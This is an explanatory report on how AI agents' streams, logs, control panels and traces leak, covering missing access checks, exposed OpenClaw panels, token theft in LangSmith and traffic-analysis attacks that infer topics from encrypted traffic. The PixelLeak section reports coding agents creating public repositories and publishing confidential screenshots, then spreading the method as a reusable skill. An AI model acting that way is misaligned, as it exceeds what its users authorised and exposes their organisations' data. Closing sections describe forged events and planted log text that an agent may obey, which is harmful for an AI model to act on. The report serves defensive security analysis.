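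| Flaw | Exploitability | Impact | Sum | Score, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow logs | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835 | 3.595 | 6.430 | 6.5 |
| LibreChat stream | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.620 | 3.595 | 5.215 | 5.3 |

The lower score makes sense if the attacker has to guess a stream's ID. Many programs use IDs with 122 random bits, which allow about 5.3 × 10³⁶ values. If LibreChat does too, an attacker making a billion guesses a second would need about 170 trillion years on average to find the first of a million open streams.

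The LibreChat advisory covers anyone who "obtains or guesses" an ID, and obtaining one may be much easier than guessing it. PraisonAI's subscription numbers contained 12 hexadecimal digits, which allow about 280 trillion values, but the server gave a working number to anyone who asked. In the Langflow test, the attacker got the ID of a victim's message from the transaction log, which another faulty endpoint had returned. LibreChat's IDs are part of a web address, and web servers commonly log requested addresses, so someone with access to such a log might find the IDs of streams that were still running.

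A secret address is also hard to take back once it has been shared. If a grocer's engineer pastes one into a support ticket, everyone who reads the ticket can use it, and the server cannot distinguish them from the engineer. An ownership check would block those readers even though they have the address.

Some services deliberately let anyone with a link read a document, which can be a sensible way to share. The link then works as a password, so the service should keep it out of logs and let the owner cancel it. LibreChat's stream IDs, by contrast, were meant to identify streams for people who had already logged in.

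assistant-ui's *Resumable Stream Deployment*, a guide for developers of chat interfaces, uses both an ID and a check. The server records who owns each stream and compares that person with the logged-in user before resuming it. If they differ, the server answers "Not Found" instead of "Forbidden", so that a stranger who tries an ID doesn't learn whether the stream exists.

The scores are inconsistent about the need for an ID. Langflow's seven endpoints also required an ID of some kind, but their advisory rates the attack's complexity as low. The advisory suggests that an attacker could find a flow's ID by brute force, which would be impractical if the IDs are long and random. Rating the complexity as high would lower the score from 8.8 to 7.5. An operator deciding which of these flaws to fix first would do better to consider who could already have seen the IDs than to rely on the scores.

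### Events delivered to the wrong client

A server can carry out every check correctly and still send an agent's data to the wrong recipient. This happened with the MCP TypeScript SDK. Suppose the grocer's agent and a rival's agent both use the same MCP server to search their own companies' logs:

1. Each agent's client program numbers its requests, starting from 0. The grocer's client sends request 4, and the server notes that the answer to request 4 belongs on the grocer's connection.
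2. Before the search finishes, the rival's client sends its own request 4. The server overwrites its note, so that the answer to request 4 now belongs on the rival's connection.
3. The grocer's search finishes, and the server sends the results to the rival.

Docker's *CVE-2026-25536* notes that this could happen "even when authorization was correctly enforced on each individual request". It could happen without an attacker whenever two clients used the server at the same time, if the server's developer had mistakenly used a single transport (the SDK's component for handling a connection) for several clients. The SDK allowed this without warning.

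Kodem's *CVE-2026-25536* describes a related fault that could occur even when each client had its own transport. If the transports shared one server object, that object kept track of only the newest one. While a tool was running, its progress messages and the server's mid-task questions to the user could then go to another client. These messages could leak silently only if the request numbers matched, but notices that the server sent outside any request always went to the client that had connected last.

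OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists the flaw as affecting versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 and labels it a "race condition", an error whose outcome depends on timing. A developer who tests a server with only one client will never see the fault, because there are no other clients' numbers to collide with. Version 1.26.0 stops with an error message if a developer reuses a transport or connects a server object that is already in use. Some badly built servers will therefore fail after the upgrade until their developers fix them, but a visible failure is better than sending one company's data to another.

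Asana's incident had a similar result, but its cause is unclear. Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 and on 4 June found a bug that could have shown customers data from other organisations. The security company UpGuard (2025) reports that users could have seen only the kinds of items their own permissions covered. Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) lists tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk, and reports that about 1,000 customers were affected.

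Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, according to Jessica Lyons in *The Register*. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, attributed the exposure to "incomplete access control enforcement". That would fit a missing tenant check better than a misdelivered reply, but without an account from Asana, either is possible. The exposed material was business data that agents retrieve, not the agents' reasoning or commands.

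Asana found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another organisation's data. It offered customers logs of their users' MCP activity and asked them to look for and delete anything that was not theirs. Tsarimi says customers of Azure SRE Agent had no comparable way to check.

### Why developers overlook streams

These cases cannot show whether developers protect streams less well than other endpoints, because they are only a few known failures with no comparison group. Three come from Langflow and two from PraisonAI, whose source code anyone can inspect. The advisories do contain some evidence about how the checks came to be missing.

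LibreChat is the best evidence that a stream can lack an access check because developers add the stream late. Its release notes list resumable streams as a feature of version 0.8.2-rc2, which is also the first version with the flaw. The flaw seems to have arrived with the new feature, in an application that already had user accounts. The dates are less helpful for the other products. OSV lists every earlier release of PraisonAI as affected by the April flaw, but it also lists the version that introduced the flaw as unknown.

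Another explanation, which the PraisonAI advisories support more directly, is that streams often run through separate code. According to the April advisory, the event server was a different component from PraisonAI's gateway server, where the developers had already fixed an earlier flaw. The June report found that PraisonAI's combined server installed the shared login check, but the dedicated event server did not. Langflow's log endpoints also had their own router, the part of a program that directs requests to the right code. The separate router may explain the missing role check, but this is an inference, because the record does not identify it as the cause.

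Langflow's protected and unprotected monitor endpoints sat side by side in one file, so separate code cannot explain the missing checks. The more likely cause is that developers had to add each check by hand. Forgetting one produced no error, and the endpoint worked normally for its intended users. If the system instead refused every request unless a developer had explicitly allowed it, the same lapse would break the feature, and someone would soon notice.

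Many of these endpoints began as debugging aids, which may also help explain the missing checks. A developer who builds a log viewer for personal use has little reason to add roles, and may not return to it when the product gains more users. The "development mode" comment in PraisonAI's code and the purpose of Langflow's logs both fit this explanation, but none of the advisories includes a reason for a missing check.

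Developers might also take less care over endpoints that only display information. This is speculation as well, and Langflow is evidence against it, because its developers left out the same checks on endpoints that deleted data.

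## How often are agent control panels, logs and recordings left open?

The advisories on PraisonAI and Langflow explain how a server could expose an agent's work, but not how many servers did. Counting them requires searching the internet for running copies, which several companies did in early 2026 for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw can read its owner's email, send messages, manage a calendar and run commands on the computer that hosts it. The developer Peter Steinberger first released it as Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot and then OpenClaw, both in the last week of January.

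The scans found tens of thousands of OpenClaw control panels that strangers could reach over the internet. Most seem to have required a login. Researchers have described only a few cases in which a stranger could get past the front page and read conversations or keys, though few researchers tried to do so.

### How a private panel becomes public

The control panel is a web page where the owner chats with the agent and changes its settings. Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, explains in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that by default only programs on the same computer can reach the panel. OpenClaw's documentation recommends using an encrypted tunnel to reach it from elsewhere, but many owners put the panel directly on the internet.

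OpenClaw still asks for a password or token when a connection comes from another machine. Cruz describes in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* how owners lose this protection by accident. Some install a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests from the internet and passes them to the panel. Every request then seems to come from the owner's computer, so the panel may let anyone in.

Versions released before the software was renamed from Moltbot to OpenClaw could also run with authentication switched off. The first OpenClaw release removed that option, but Cruz's employer, the security ratings company Bitsight, saw the number of Moltbot installations continue to rise. A login can also provide almost no protection, because OpenClaw set no minimum strength for passwords or tokens. In Cruz's test, it accepted the single letter "a".

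### Who counted, and what they counted

A day after the software's second renaming, Censys searched its scan data for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it may have missed panels that already had the new name. Bitsight built its own test for OpenClaw and ran it across the whole internet every day for almost two weeks, but only on port 18789, OpenClaw's default.

The most widely quoted figures come from SecurityScorecard, another ratings company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports an early total, and *The Register*'s *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reports a much higher one. In March, two people outside Censys searched its data and got very different results. One was the security blogger behind CyberDesserts, who wrote *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That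 February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The other was Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks, who ran a search during an interview at the RSAC conference, according to Claw Times.

| Who counted | When in 2026 | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Panels with one of the two older titles | 21,639 |
| Bitsight, reported by Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Different installations seen on the default port, added up over the period | More than 30,000 |
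| SecurityScorecard, reported by Infosecurity Magazine | February | Installations, at 28,663 internet addresses | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard, reported by *The Register* | February | Installations | More than 135,000 |
| Maor, reported by Claw Times | March | Results of a live Censys search | Almost 500,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Censys results on four ports, from scans in the previous two days | 63,070 |

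All these figures concern panels or installations that a scanner could reach. None is a count of panels without a login, although headlines that call the panels "exposed" can give that impression.

### Why the totals differ

The counts differ partly because the number of reachable panels grew. Censys saw it rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, and Bitsight's daily count rose by 177% between 27 and 28 January. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* explains that the company published its results on a dashboard that refreshed every 15 minutes. Journalists who looked at different times therefore got different numbers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 28,663 addresses on 9 February, while the security company Penligent attributes 42,900 to SecurityScorecard's research of the same date.

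The scanners also counted different things. One internet address can host several installations, and SecurityScorecard's early figures average 1.4 per address. Bitsight's total includes panels that were online for only part of the two-week period, so it is higher than the number a stranger could have reached on any one day. If Bitsight identified installations by address, it would also have counted a home computer more than once if its address changed during that time.

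Counts also differ because scanners can recognise OpenClaw in different ways, such as by a page title, an open port, or the wording of a server's replies. CyberDesserts warns that two methods used on the same day can give totals that differ by a factor of 1,000. Maor's total is about eight times that of CyberDesserts, although both came from Censys in the same month. A real fall of that size would be surprising, so the two searches probably used different terms. CyberDesserts published its query, which makes its figure easier to check.

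Some of the panels may have been honeypots, decoy systems that security researchers make look vulnerable to see who attacks them. *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) is one day's log from a decoy OpenClaw panel. A scanner that recognises OpenClaw by the appearance of its page could easily count a convincing decoy as someone's assistant. It is unclear how many decoys the totals include.

These problems make it hard to tell whether owners responded to the warnings. CyberDesserts compared its own count of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks. But compared with Censys' January figure, exposure had almost tripled. Neither comparison is sound, because the first uses two companies' scanners and the second uses two different searches. Some owners probably closed their panels, but measuring the change would require the same scanner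 and the same search on both dates.

### How many panels let strangers in?

Censys found that most of the panels it could reach required a token before a visitor could see or do anything, but it published no percentage. The best evidence on the rest comes from Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security testing company Dvuln, who found more than 1,800 panels through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes O'Reilly as saying that eight of the panels "examined manually" had no authentication. Those eight let a visitor run commands and read the agent's configuration. Another 47 had a working login, according to the blog HackingPassion, and the others had varying levels of protection.

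O'Reilly did not open all 1,800 panels, so the share that were open may be higher than 0.4% (eight of 1,800). If the 47 panels with a working login were part of the same manual check, O'Reilly examined at least 55, and at most about 15% of those examined had no login. Applying these two rates to Censys' 21,639 panels would give between about 100 and 3,100 open ones, if the panels O'Reilly chose were typical.

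The security company Straiker found 333 installations in 20 countries through ZoomEye, another search engine of this kind. Across its ZoomEye and Shodan searches, it found only "a couple" of panels without a login. Straiker relied on what the search engines had recorded and did not try the panels itself, so it could have missed some that had no login.

A panel without a login may hold nothing private, since many people were trying OpenClaw out on a new rented server, so someone has to look inside to find out. Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, reports that in multiple cases outsiders could retrieve keys and browse full histories of private chats. Resecurity's *Clawdbot Moltbot* describes several cases in which attackers could have reached keys and chats or run commands on the host computer. MITRE (2026), in an investigation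 of attacks on OpenClaw, describes a researcher who used an exposed panel to reach stored credentials and then gained full control of the container the agent ran in.

These reports confirm that some panels leaked, but they probably overlap. Constantinescu describes "a recent investigation" that found hundreds of panels. That investigation may well be O'Reilly's, and MITRE's case also dates from January. Adding the reports together could count the same few panels two or three times.

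The small number of confirmed leaks is also weak evidence that leaks were rare. Reading messages in someone else's panel without permission can be a crime, so researchers who count panels usually stop at the login page, or where one should have appeared. Attackers have no reason to stop there. Cruz quotes the operator of a honeypot that received its first probes within minutes. Some visitors ignored the language model, connected directly to the panel's WebSocket and tried to bypass the login.

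Other decoys attracted less interest. The one in *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* received 14 probes from eight addresses on 27 May, all generic and low-severity. According to CyberDesserts, GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning, recorded 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's default port on 31 March and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software can use that port too, so not all of these probes were aimed at OpenClaw.

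SecurityScorecard also flagged 12,812 installations as vulnerable to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run programs on them, and linked 549 to earlier breaches. Neither figure is a count of leaks. An attacker may never exploit a vulnerability, and the link to earlier breaches is a correlation that does not show that OpenClaw caused the breach or that anyone read the agent's records.

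### Logs and traces that other companies hold

OpenClaw's owners mostly leaked their own records, but people who use an AI service run by another company depend on that company to protect theirs. In January 2025, Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database of logs open to the internet with no login. It contained more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Wiz limited its queries for ethical reasons, so its finding shows that the records were readable but not whether anyone else had copied them.

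DeepSeek's database held the logs of a chatbot company. Companies that build agents often send their traces to a specialised service, where developers can search them and find out why a run failed. One of the largest is LangSmith, from the company LangChain. Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain* puts its volume at nearly a billion events a day, and describes a flaw that allowed an attacker to take over a user's account:

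1. LangSmith's Studio, a page for inspecting agents, let developers choose the server from which it fetched data. A web link to Studio could include the address of that server, and Studio did not check the address.
2. An attacker prepared a link that named the attacker's own server.
3. When a logged-in user's browser opened the link, Studio sent its requests to that server and included the user's access token.
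4. The attacker had five minutes to use the token before it expired. During that time the attacker could do whatever the user could do in LangSmith.

One click by the night engineer at the grocer could have let an attacker change settings, delete projects, and read the checkout investigation and any older traces in the same workspace. According to Miggo Security, LangSmith let customers mask chosen inputs and outputs, but traces often kept the raw details developers need for debugging, such as database queries, customer records and source code.

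The CVE Program's official record, *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026), scores the flaw, CVE-2026-25750, at 8.5 under CVSS 4.0 and states that the attacker had to persuade the user to click a link. Miggo Security considers the attack easier, because a malicious web page could open the link in the background as soon as the user visited. Either way, the attacker needed a logged-in victim, whereas someone listening in on Azure SRE Agent's hub needed only their own account.

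The five-minute limit was a modest protection, because a program can download many traces in that time. According to the record, an attacker could repeat the attack if the same user clicked again. CISA judged that an attacker could automate the attack.

Miggo Security reported the flaw on 1 December 2025. LangChain fixed its cloud service later that month, though Miggo Security gives both the 15th and the 20th as the date. Customers who ran LangSmith on their own servers had to install version 0.12.71, which LangChain released on 20 December. In its advisory of 7 January 2026, LangChain reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

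Every LangSmith customer had the flaw until LangChain fixed it, and the fix reached all cloud customers at once without any action on their part. An internet scan would therefore not have helped measure this exposure. The important measure is how many users opened a malicious link, and the available evidence suggests that none did. That evidence is more informative than a scan that stops at a login page, but it still depends on what LangChain could see in its own records.

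### Screenshots that agents published themselves

Agents also record their work in screenshots. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a screen's layout will often want before-and-after screenshots so that a colleague can review the change. In September 2026 the security company Glow reported that some agents had been posting these screenshots publicly. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, in more than 900 repositories (project folders) on GitHub. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, gives the number of organisations as 343.

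Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, explains that the leak happened because GitHub's image upload for code reviews works only in a web browser, while coding agents type commands. Agents that could not attach a screenshot to a private review put it in a public repository instead, where the reviewer could see it, but so could everyone else.

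At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots that included a utility company's billing records. At a financial services firm, the images showed a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client, and two recordings showed the system the firm used to move money.

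Developers at about a third of the organisations used gitshot, an open-source program that puts review screenshots online. In several large ones, the agent itself found the program and began using it. Gitshot puts its images under a tag called `_gitshot`, so anyone who knows the name can easily find them.

The practice could also spread among agents. Agents at one software vendor began publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen had saved the method as a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent reuses. They then uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of features weeks or months from release. That vendor accounts for a noticeable part of Glow's total, so an average of about 40 images per organisation would be misleading.

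Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model. The task was to change the colour of a header in a version of Minesweeper and show the result. The agent reasoned that GitHub could not display images from the private repository to reviewers, so it created a public one for two screenshots. It also mentioned a requirement that the private repository contain only the game's single file, which ruled out an obvious place to store the images, even if they would not have displayed properly there. The test shows that a capable agent may choose this workaround, but not how often agents do so in ordinary work.

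PixelLeak is stronger evidence of actual exposure than the OpenClaw scans, because Glow found the images themselves and not just a page that might lead to them. Glow's total is still hard to interpret because it includes both billing records and much less serious images, such as one of a new button. The figures also cannot give a rate, because it is unclear how many screenshots agents handled safely over the same period. The true total is probably higher, since Glow expects that it missed some organisations.

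The agents made the images public using permissions that the developers already had, so outsiders did not have to get past an access check. In 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub organisation, where its security team was unlikely to look. Scanners that search for leaked passwords would not have helped much either, because they read text, not images.

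### What surveys can add

Press coverage of agent security also quotes survey findings, including that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions and that only 14.4% had fully approved their agents. These figures can indicate how worried security staff are and whether companies have an approval process, but they are less useful for estimating how often outsiders read agents' records. For example, a stranger could watch Azure SRE Agent even when it was doing exactly what its owner wanted.

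Self-reported surveys have other weaknesses. Companies that sell security products often run or pay for them, the people who choose to answer may not be typical, and respondents may disagree about what counts as exceeding a permission. Above all, people can report only what they have noticed. The manufacturer's billing screenshots were still online when Glow contacted it, so its security team could honestly have told a survey the week before that no agent had leaked anything.

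## What can an eavesdropper learn from an encrypted stream?

Even if a service checks every caller correctly and encrypts every connection, an eavesdropper may still learn something about what an agent is doing. Encryption hides what messages contain, but not how large they are, when they travel or in which direction. Another person on the same Wi-Fi network, an internet provider, or a government with access to the provider's equipment can record these details. Drawing conclusions from them is called traffic analysis.

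### What sizes and pauses give away

A language model writes in pieces, each a word or part of a word. (Developers call these pieces tokens, but they have nothing to do with access tokens.) Many services send each piece as soon as the model produces it, so that the user can watch the answer appear. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, explain in *Whisper Leak* that modern encryption makes each message longer by a constant amount:

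encrypted size = original size + constant

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NETECHO* that DeepSeek's web chatbot added a fixed 102 bytes around each piece of text. Suppose the grocer's agent does the same, and the night engineer is following the checkout investigation over a hotel's Wi-Fi. A stranger on that network records six messages.

| Time (seconds) | Encrypted size (bytes) | Size minus 102 | What the agent sent |
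|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 110 | 8 | "Payments" |
| 0.03 | 107 | 5 | " have" |
| 0.06 | 109 | 7 | " failed" |
| 0.09 | 103 | 1 | "." |
| 0.12 | 342 | 240 | A command that logs in to the orders database |
| 4.12 | 262 | 160 | The database's refusal |

The stranger sees only the first two columns, but can work out the third by opening an account with the same service and measuring the constant. The lengths 8, 5, 7 and 1 limit which words the agent could have sent, and a one-character piece is almost certainly punctuation. The large message and the four seconds of silence after it suggest that the agent started a tool and waited for the result.

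If a 240-character command contains a password, an eavesdropper can't work out the password from the size of the whole command. An event that the server sends in one message therefore reveals much less of its text than an answer sent piece by piece.

The timing of ordinary text can also help an eavesdropper identify a user's query. Some services speed up a model by guessing several pieces of text ahead and having the model check them together, so predictable passages arrive in larger groups. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study that used this pattern to pick out a user's query from 50 known ones with over 75% accuracy. When the researchers made the model's answers more varied, accuracy for one of the four speed-up methods fell to 24%, still well above the 2% expected from random guessing.

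### From word lengths to text

Even with every length known, many sentences remain possible. If the two gaps in "She has a ___ and a ___" need nouns of four and five letters, English has nearly 800,000 possible combinations. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, narrowed the choice by training two language models on GPT-4's past answers. One model guessed the start of an answer from its lengths, and the other continued from there, using the previous guess as context. AI assistants often open with stock phrases, which made the guessing easier.

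Weiss and colleagues reported that they accurately reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. These figures probably describe only the opening of each response, because the detailed results in their preprint show that the corresponding figures there, 29% and 55%, covered only the first segment, roughly a sentence. Over whole responses, close reconstructions fell to 5.5% and correct topics to 38%.

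The test for a correct topic was also loose. A reconstruction about alcohol harming sleep counted as a success when the real sentence was about alcohol harming the liver. On live traffic, the method identified the topic of 30% to 53% of response openings from web assistants, but only 18% from OpenAI's API, which sent the pieces of text in pairs.

NetEcho, the system that Zhang, Wu and colleagues built, tries to recover the user's prompt as well as the answer:

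1. The attacker uses the same application as the victim and records thousands of conversations along with their encrypted traffic.
2. A program searches this collection for conversations whose traffic resembles the victim's.
3. A language model writes an answer similar to the ones found, using only words whose lengths fit the victim's traffic.
4. A second model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guess to the application, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's, and uses the closest matches to improve the next round.

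In tests on medical and legal conversations, NetEcho produced text at least 50% similar to the original in 95% of cases on average. That threshold was low for the medical prompts because they followed a common template. The prompts the program found in step 2 already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity of meaning before either model had written anything.

The legal answers are better evidence. Their character-by-character similarity to the original rose from 0.42 after the search to 0.90 for DeepSeek's chatbot, but only to 0.49 for the programming interface of OpenAI's GPT-4o. An attacker can therefore sometimes get close to the actual text if an application uses standard wording and the attacker can collect many examples of it. An investigation full of one company's server names would probably be much harder to reconstruct.

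### Recognising a topic, an agent or a model

An eavesdropper may be able to infer the topic of a conversation without decrypting it. In Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to tell the money-laundering questions from the others by the sizes and timing of the packets.

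Studies of this kind use several scores:

- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.
- Recall is the share of real targets that the classifier finds.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. With several categories, researchers often average the F1 of each.
- Balanced accuracy is the average recall across all categories. If 90 of an agent's 100 runs are routine and 10 are emergencies, a classifier that labels every run "routine" has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

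Whisper Leak's main score averages precision over different levels of recall. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and 71% for the least vulnerable one.

Agents may be easier to recognise than chatbots because their tools produce distinctive traffic patterns. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded traffic between users and a range of agents. A web search produced one burst of data for the search and another for the summary. Image generation produced some text, then a pause, then a large burst, while plain conversation flowed fairly evenly. Their system, AgentPrint, counts the packets and bytes in short slices of time and identifies the agent from the pattern.

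In September, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) published a larger collection of recordings in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They ran ten fairly small open models on their own server and sent each model 60 prompts, repeating each prompt 100 times. They also recorded teams of agents doing ten kinds of work, such as fixing bugs and analysing contracts. In this part of the study, the observer saw the traffic between the agents and their model.

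| What the observer tried to identify | Possible answers | Score | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent was running (AgentPrint) | 50 | F1 of 0.866 | 2% |
| What the agent was doing (AgentPrint) | 5 | F1 of 0.924 | 20% |
| Which model was answering (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 10 | 97.7% balanced accuracy | 10% |
| What kind of prompt the user sent (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 6 | 76.7% accuracy | 17% |
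| What a team of agents was working on (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 10 | Up to 90.7% accuracy | 10% |

The last three scores are the study's headline figures. Its detailed results are somewhat lower, at 95.7% for identifying the model (92% with twenty candidates) and about 86% for identifying a team's work. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic still identified the team's work 67% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. But accuracy fell to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams organised differently.

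AgentPrint can also profile a user over time, since a doctor and a programmer tend to use different agents. For simulated users, it ranked the correct occupational group in the top three of twelve 73.9% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. In a test with 49 real people the figure was 69.1%, but that test was easier because it used their preferences among agents instead of intercepted traffic.

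### Known lists and rare targets

Every score in the table comes from a closed test, in which the right answer is always among those in the classifier's training data. Someone watching a hotel's Wi-Fi can't assume this. If a guest uses an agent that isn't among the 50 a classifier was trained on, the classifier may still identify it as one of them with high confidence.

When Zhang and colleagues added agents that the classifier had not seen before, AgentPrint's median F1 fell only from above 0.85 to above 0.80. However, they had designed their prompts to trigger each agent's special functions. They note that an email-writing agent answering a casual health question may produce no distinctive pattern.

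Eavesdroppers face a larger problem when the conversations they want are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of conversations on one sensitive topic and wrongly flags 1% of all others. The table shows the results for 100 target conversations and a growing number of unrelated ones.

| Unrelated conversations | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 for the target | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
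| 100 | 90 | 1 | 98.9% | 0.94 | 94.5% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 100 | 47.4% | 0.62 | 94.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.02 | 94.5% |

The classifier and its balanced accuracy are the same in all three rows, but in the last row more than 99% of its alarms are false. High balanced accuracy in a closed test is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a busy network.

McDonald and Bar Or estimated precision with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision if the attacker accepted finding only 5% to 20% of the targets. They projected precision of only about 1% for GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, which had scored 90% on the main measure.

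The projections of 100% precision are uncertain because even a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 1 in 3,900, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million unrelated conversations would produce about 256 false alarms, and if the classifier found 20 of the 100 targets, its precision would be 7%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading these projections conservatively, although they expect attackers with more training data to get better results than theirs.

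### What padding, batching and timing changes can hide

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft used padding, adding meaningless text of random length to each message so that its size no longer matches the length of the words inside. Mistral's change has a similar effect.

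Whisper Leak's main results predate these changes, but McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, where defences worked unusually poorly. They measured padding on real traffic from Microsoft's servers and simulated the other two.

| Defence | Cost | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding each message with random text | More data | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching five pieces of text into one message | A short delay | 98.2% | 94.8% |
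| Injecting dummy packets at random times | Two to three times the data | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, describes the risk that remains after padding as no longer practical. That can be consistent with a score of 92.9%, because the projection for GPT-4o shows that a similar score can go with very poor precision when the topic is rare. However, Microsoft was judging its own fix, and against the attack methods of the time.

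Batching worked better on most other models, where groups of five removed most of the risk, and it added little delay. In the September benchmark, the models' messages typically arrived 19 to 52 milliseconds apart. Waiting for five at that speed would delay the first by about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which few readers would notice.

These defences suit agents less well, because an agent's stream has long pauses while its tools run. Padding every message in the grocer's example to 342 bytes would double the data and hide the word lengths, but the stranger would still see the four-second wait. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all size information from their recordings of agent teams, the classifier still identified the work 54% to 59% of the time.

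Sending messages of equal size at fixed intervals, with dummy messages during the pauses, would hide the pauses too. At 342 bytes every 0.03 seconds, a twenty-minute investigation would use about 14 megabytes. One engineer would hardly notice, but a vendor would have to pay for the extra traffic on every stream, and large tool results would arrive more slowly. An eavesdropper could still see when the session began and ended.

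A vendor's protection can also disappear before the stream reaches the user. In 2025, Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined seven common ways of building AI applications and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI and Google run themselves. OpenAI's programming interface usually sent pieces in pairs, but a chatbot they built on top of it split the pairs up. This raised the researchers' accuracy at picking the right topic out of ten from 73% to 92% for medical conversations and from 81% to 89% for legal ones. If the grocer built its own dashboard for the agent, it would need to check what its server sends to the engineer's browser.

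### How the threat compares with direct access

An outsider needed only an account and a web address to connect to Azure SRE Agent's hub and receive commands and passwords in plain text. Traffic analysis takes more work and reveals less, because the attacker needs a position on the network path and a set of example recordings, and usually learns only a probable topic or the probable identity of an agent.

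Even a company watching its own network faces some of these limits. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why unapproved agents are hard to find this way. The company can see an encrypted connection to an AI service, often through equipment that unrelated services share, but not which program opened it.

iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used Whisper Leak against real users. That is weak evidence, because someone who only records passing traffic leaves no trace for a provider to find.

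For most companies that run agents, a missing access check is a more urgent problem than traffic analysis. The stranger at the hotel might learn that the grocer's engineer was running a long investigation at 2 a.m., but not the password to the orders database. Traffic analysis is more dangerous when the topic is the secret. A government that monitors its country's networks can already capture the traffic, and a probable match on a banned subject may be enough for it to start questioning someone.

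## What happens when outsiders can write to an agent's logs or command channel?

An outsider who can write to an agent's stream may do damage without learning anything, whereas one who can only read it may steal information but cannot change what the agent does. If a stranger falsely reports in the grocer's event stream that payments have recovered, the night engineer may go back to bed while the shop is still down. If the stranger's text ends up in a log that the agent reads, the agent may mistake it for an instruction and carry it out with its own permissions. A stranger who reaches the agent's command channel can give it instructions directly, without having to fool the agent or the engineer.

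Removing passwords from the stream limits what a listener can learn, but it doesn't prevent any of this.

### Forged events in PraisonAI

PraisonAI, whose event server let strangers read agents' work, also had a server that let strangers add messages to the stream. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3528* (2026), its `/publish` endpoint accepted a message from anyone who could reach it and passed the message to every connected client. The sender chose the message's type and content, and the reply gave the number of connected clients, which showed whether anyone was watching.

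The server let operators set a token, but its code never checked that token against anything callers sent, so setting one gave no protection.

By default, only programs on the same computer could reach the server, but operators who run it in a container or in the cloud often change that. The flaw's CVSS score of 4.3 is calculated for an attacker on a neighbouring network and a low loss of integrity. For a server open to the internet, the score would be 5.3. The damage would depend on who or what received the forged message. A dashboard would only display it, but a program that starts a job when it receives a certain event might start that job.

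Version 1.6.59 fixed the flaw. The advisory's suggested repair would check tokens only if the operator had set one, so a server with no token would still accept forged events. If the developers used that code unchanged, they repeated the open default that had undermined their earlier fix.

### Logs as a way to reach the agent

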